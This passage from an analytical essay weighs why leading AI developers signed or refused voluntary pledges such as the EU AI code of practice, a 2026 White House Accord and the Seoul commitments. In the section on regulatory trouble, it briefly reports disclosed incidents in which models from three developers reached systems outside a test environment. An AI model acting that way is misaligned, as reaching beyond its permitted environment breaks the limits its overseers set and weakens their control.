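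However, the threat from the White House itself may not have been very frightening. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the industry would have run either of the proposed bodies. Trump has repeatedly said he would rather let the companies police themselves.

A more serious difficulty is that some signatories wanted stricter rules. Amodei and Altman had asked for guardrails, and Hassabis had supported the regulator. A company that would welcome a law has no reason to sign a pledge to prevent one. The Accord's text may have made signing easier for these companies, since it allows that its measures could one day become law. Meta could sign it as a substitute for regulation and Anthropic as a first step towards it.

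Microsoft and Amazon may have been free-riding. If the Accord keeps a regulator away, they benefit as much as the six companies that signed. But free-riding makes sense only if signing is a burden, and it should have added little to what these two had already accepted under the EU code. Nothing suggests that the organisers stopped at six signatories because six was enough. Free-riding gets half a mark here because it allows for some firms staying out but doesn't explain why these two did.

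### Benefits for signatories

The EU code offers its signatories regulatory advantages. The Commission promises in its FAQ that, for companies that follow the code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. A signatory that doesn't meet every commitment immediately gets the benefit of the doubt. Other developers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the AI Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected smaller fines.

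This is the same kind of benefit that seems to have attracted firms to the EPA's 33/50 programme, but here the regulator promised it openly. It is the simplest explanation for why five of the seven leading developers signed the whole code. Google's lukewarm statement is consistent with it, since a company that dislikes a law may still want the easiest way to comply.

However, Meta could have had the benefits on the same terms and turned them down. xAI gave up the benefits of two chapters by not signing them, so it has to show compliance with those parts of the Act in some other way. The benefits determine what a firm loses by refusing, but they can't explain either choice on their own.

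The American administration's attitude may have made refusing easier. Bertuzzi notes that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so a company that refused could expect some sympathy from it. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also needed the administration's goodwill, and they all signed.

The Accord offers very little in comparison. Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had lunch with the president without signing anything, so access to him was not limited to signatories. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. A firm outside those meetings may have less say over rules that could later bind it, which ought to worry Microsoft and Amazon more than most.

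Trouble with regulators is another possible motive. Innes and Sam found that firms with past enforcement actions were more likely to join 33/50. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment, Infosecurity Magazine reports. All three signed the Accord, whose first layer asks companies to prevent such incidents. But Google, Nvidia and xAI signed without disclosing any, so embarrassment over such incidents can explain at most half of the signatures.

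### The cost of the terms

Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI refused part of it, and both blamed its terms. Companies don't always give their real reasons, but a later choice by Meta supports its explanation.

In 2026 the EU introduced another voluntary code, on marking and labelling content made by AI. Like the earlier code, it helps companies comply with the AI Act and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission (2026) names Meta among the companies that had signed by the end of July. Meta had refused the earlier code, although the regulator was the same and the benefits were much the same. The main difference between the codes was what Meta would have to do under each. Meta's view of Brussels may also have softened in the year between the two decisions. Even so, this comparison is the best single piece of evidence in the record for any of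 the six explanations.

It also counts against the idea that Meta refuses European pledges on principle, or simply to please Washington.

xAI's choice is informative for a similar reason. The code let companies sign its chapters separately, so xAI could show which terms it objected to. It accepted the chapter on safety, which applies only to the most advanced models and demands the most work from their developers, and refused the ones on transparency and copyright. This suggests that "cost" here meant legal exposure, or a loss of freedom over training data, more than the expense of testing models.

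Meta's signature on the Accord deserves much less weight because Zuckerberg drafted the text, and people rarely draft promises they would refuse to sign. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the EU code. Ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access to the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 participants. If so, the terms partly reflect what the likely signatories would accept, and it is not surprising that most of them signed.

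This explanation clearly fails for Microsoft and Amazon. Both had agreed to the code's long safety chapter, yet neither signed the one-page Accord, which required much less. The Accord does contain one unusual requirement, an independent board committee to oversee safety, and directors may have disliked it. Signing may also have carried a legal risk not stated in the text. American law treats a company's false statements to the public as deceptive, and the FTC was already investigating AI companies, so a public promise could be used against a firm that failed to keep it. Neither company is known to have raised these concerns.

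Reluctance to sign a rival's text might also decide a close case, but it can't be the main reason companies refuse. It would explain why Amazon and Google didn't sign the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which was led by Microsoft, their biggest rival in cloud computing. It would also explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the White House Accord, which Meta drafted. But Google and OpenAI did sign that accord, even though they compete with Meta more directly than Amazon does.

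The Seoul commitments fit the cost explanation better than any other pledge. They offered no formal benefits, and no government threatened firms that refused. They also had the broadest support, probably because a company that sets its own limit can keep its promise at little cost. But easy terms don't guarantee wide participation. The EPA's 33/50 programme also let firms choose their own targets, and most of the firms it invited still refused. The AI developers were few and well known, and two governments were watching them at a summit, so a refusal was much more noticeable.

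### Copying rivals

Google began its announcement on the EU code by noting that it would join several other companies, including American ones. Its rivals' decisions may have reassured it, but the deadline could also explain the timing. The Commission had asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, and firms with the same deadline can sign at about the same time without copying each other.

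The holdouts are evidence against the theory that firms sign because their rivals do. xAI signed only one chapter of the code when most of its large rivals had signed all of it or were about to. Meta still has not signed, though those rivals have been signatories for more than a year. Six prominent companies signed the Accord on the same day, but Microsoft and Amazon had not joined them two months later, when officials met the signatories. The list was still the same six, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had bought.

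Apple signed the 2023 commitments in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies and a month after announcing its own generative AI features. Before that announcement, it had little that most of the commitments could apply to. Its new products explain the timing at least as well as its rivals' signatures do.

Only one of the five pledges, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, grew in a way that looks much like a bandwagon, from 34 members to more than 150. But Amazon, Apple and Google didn't join at the start, and the growth alone doesn't show whether later members were copying earlier ones. Imitation may matter more for small firms, which gain from being listed beside Microsoft, than for companies whose names attract the others.

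### What so few firms can't show

Of the seven leading developers, Meta and xAI didn't sign the full EU code, and two other companies didn't sign the Accord. This is weak evidence of two camps, one that accepts detailed European rules and another that prefers loose American ones, because the lack of overlap would often arise by chance. There are 21 possible pairs among the seven companies, and 10 of them include neither Meta nor xAI. If the two that stayed out of the Accord had been picked at random, there would therefore be no overlap about 48 per cent of the time.

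Governments also choose whom to invite. The White House approached companies in rounds in 2023, so whether a company signed in July or September may depend more on when it was invited than on how willing it was. Mistral AI is French and had only just started when the White House announced the first commitments, so its absence is hardly a refusal. Even at the lunch in 2026, it isn't clear whether every guest had a real chance to sign. Palantir and the chip maker AMD attended without signing, perhaps because neither mainly develops frontier models, though Nvidia doesn't either and it signed.

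Most "No" entries in the table are therefore weak evidence that a firm refused. Meta certainly refused the EU code, because it said so, and xAI certainly refused two of the code's chapters. Microsoft and Amazon probably decided against the Accord, since Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were in the room, but they may have been waiting for their lawyers or boards and could still sign.

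The companies' beliefs are the largest unknown. Finkel and Muller asked people about their beliefs before they protested, but nobody is known to have asked executives, before they decided, whether they thought a pledge would succeed or needed their company. The low marks for group success and unity therefore rest on guesses about what executives believed. Anyone can read a pledge's terms and official benefits, which gives a theory about terms an unfair advantage in this comparison. Zuckerberg's hopeful remark about the whole industry doesn't show what he believed before signing, because he made it just afterward, and the German protesters also became more confident in their groups' success after protesting.
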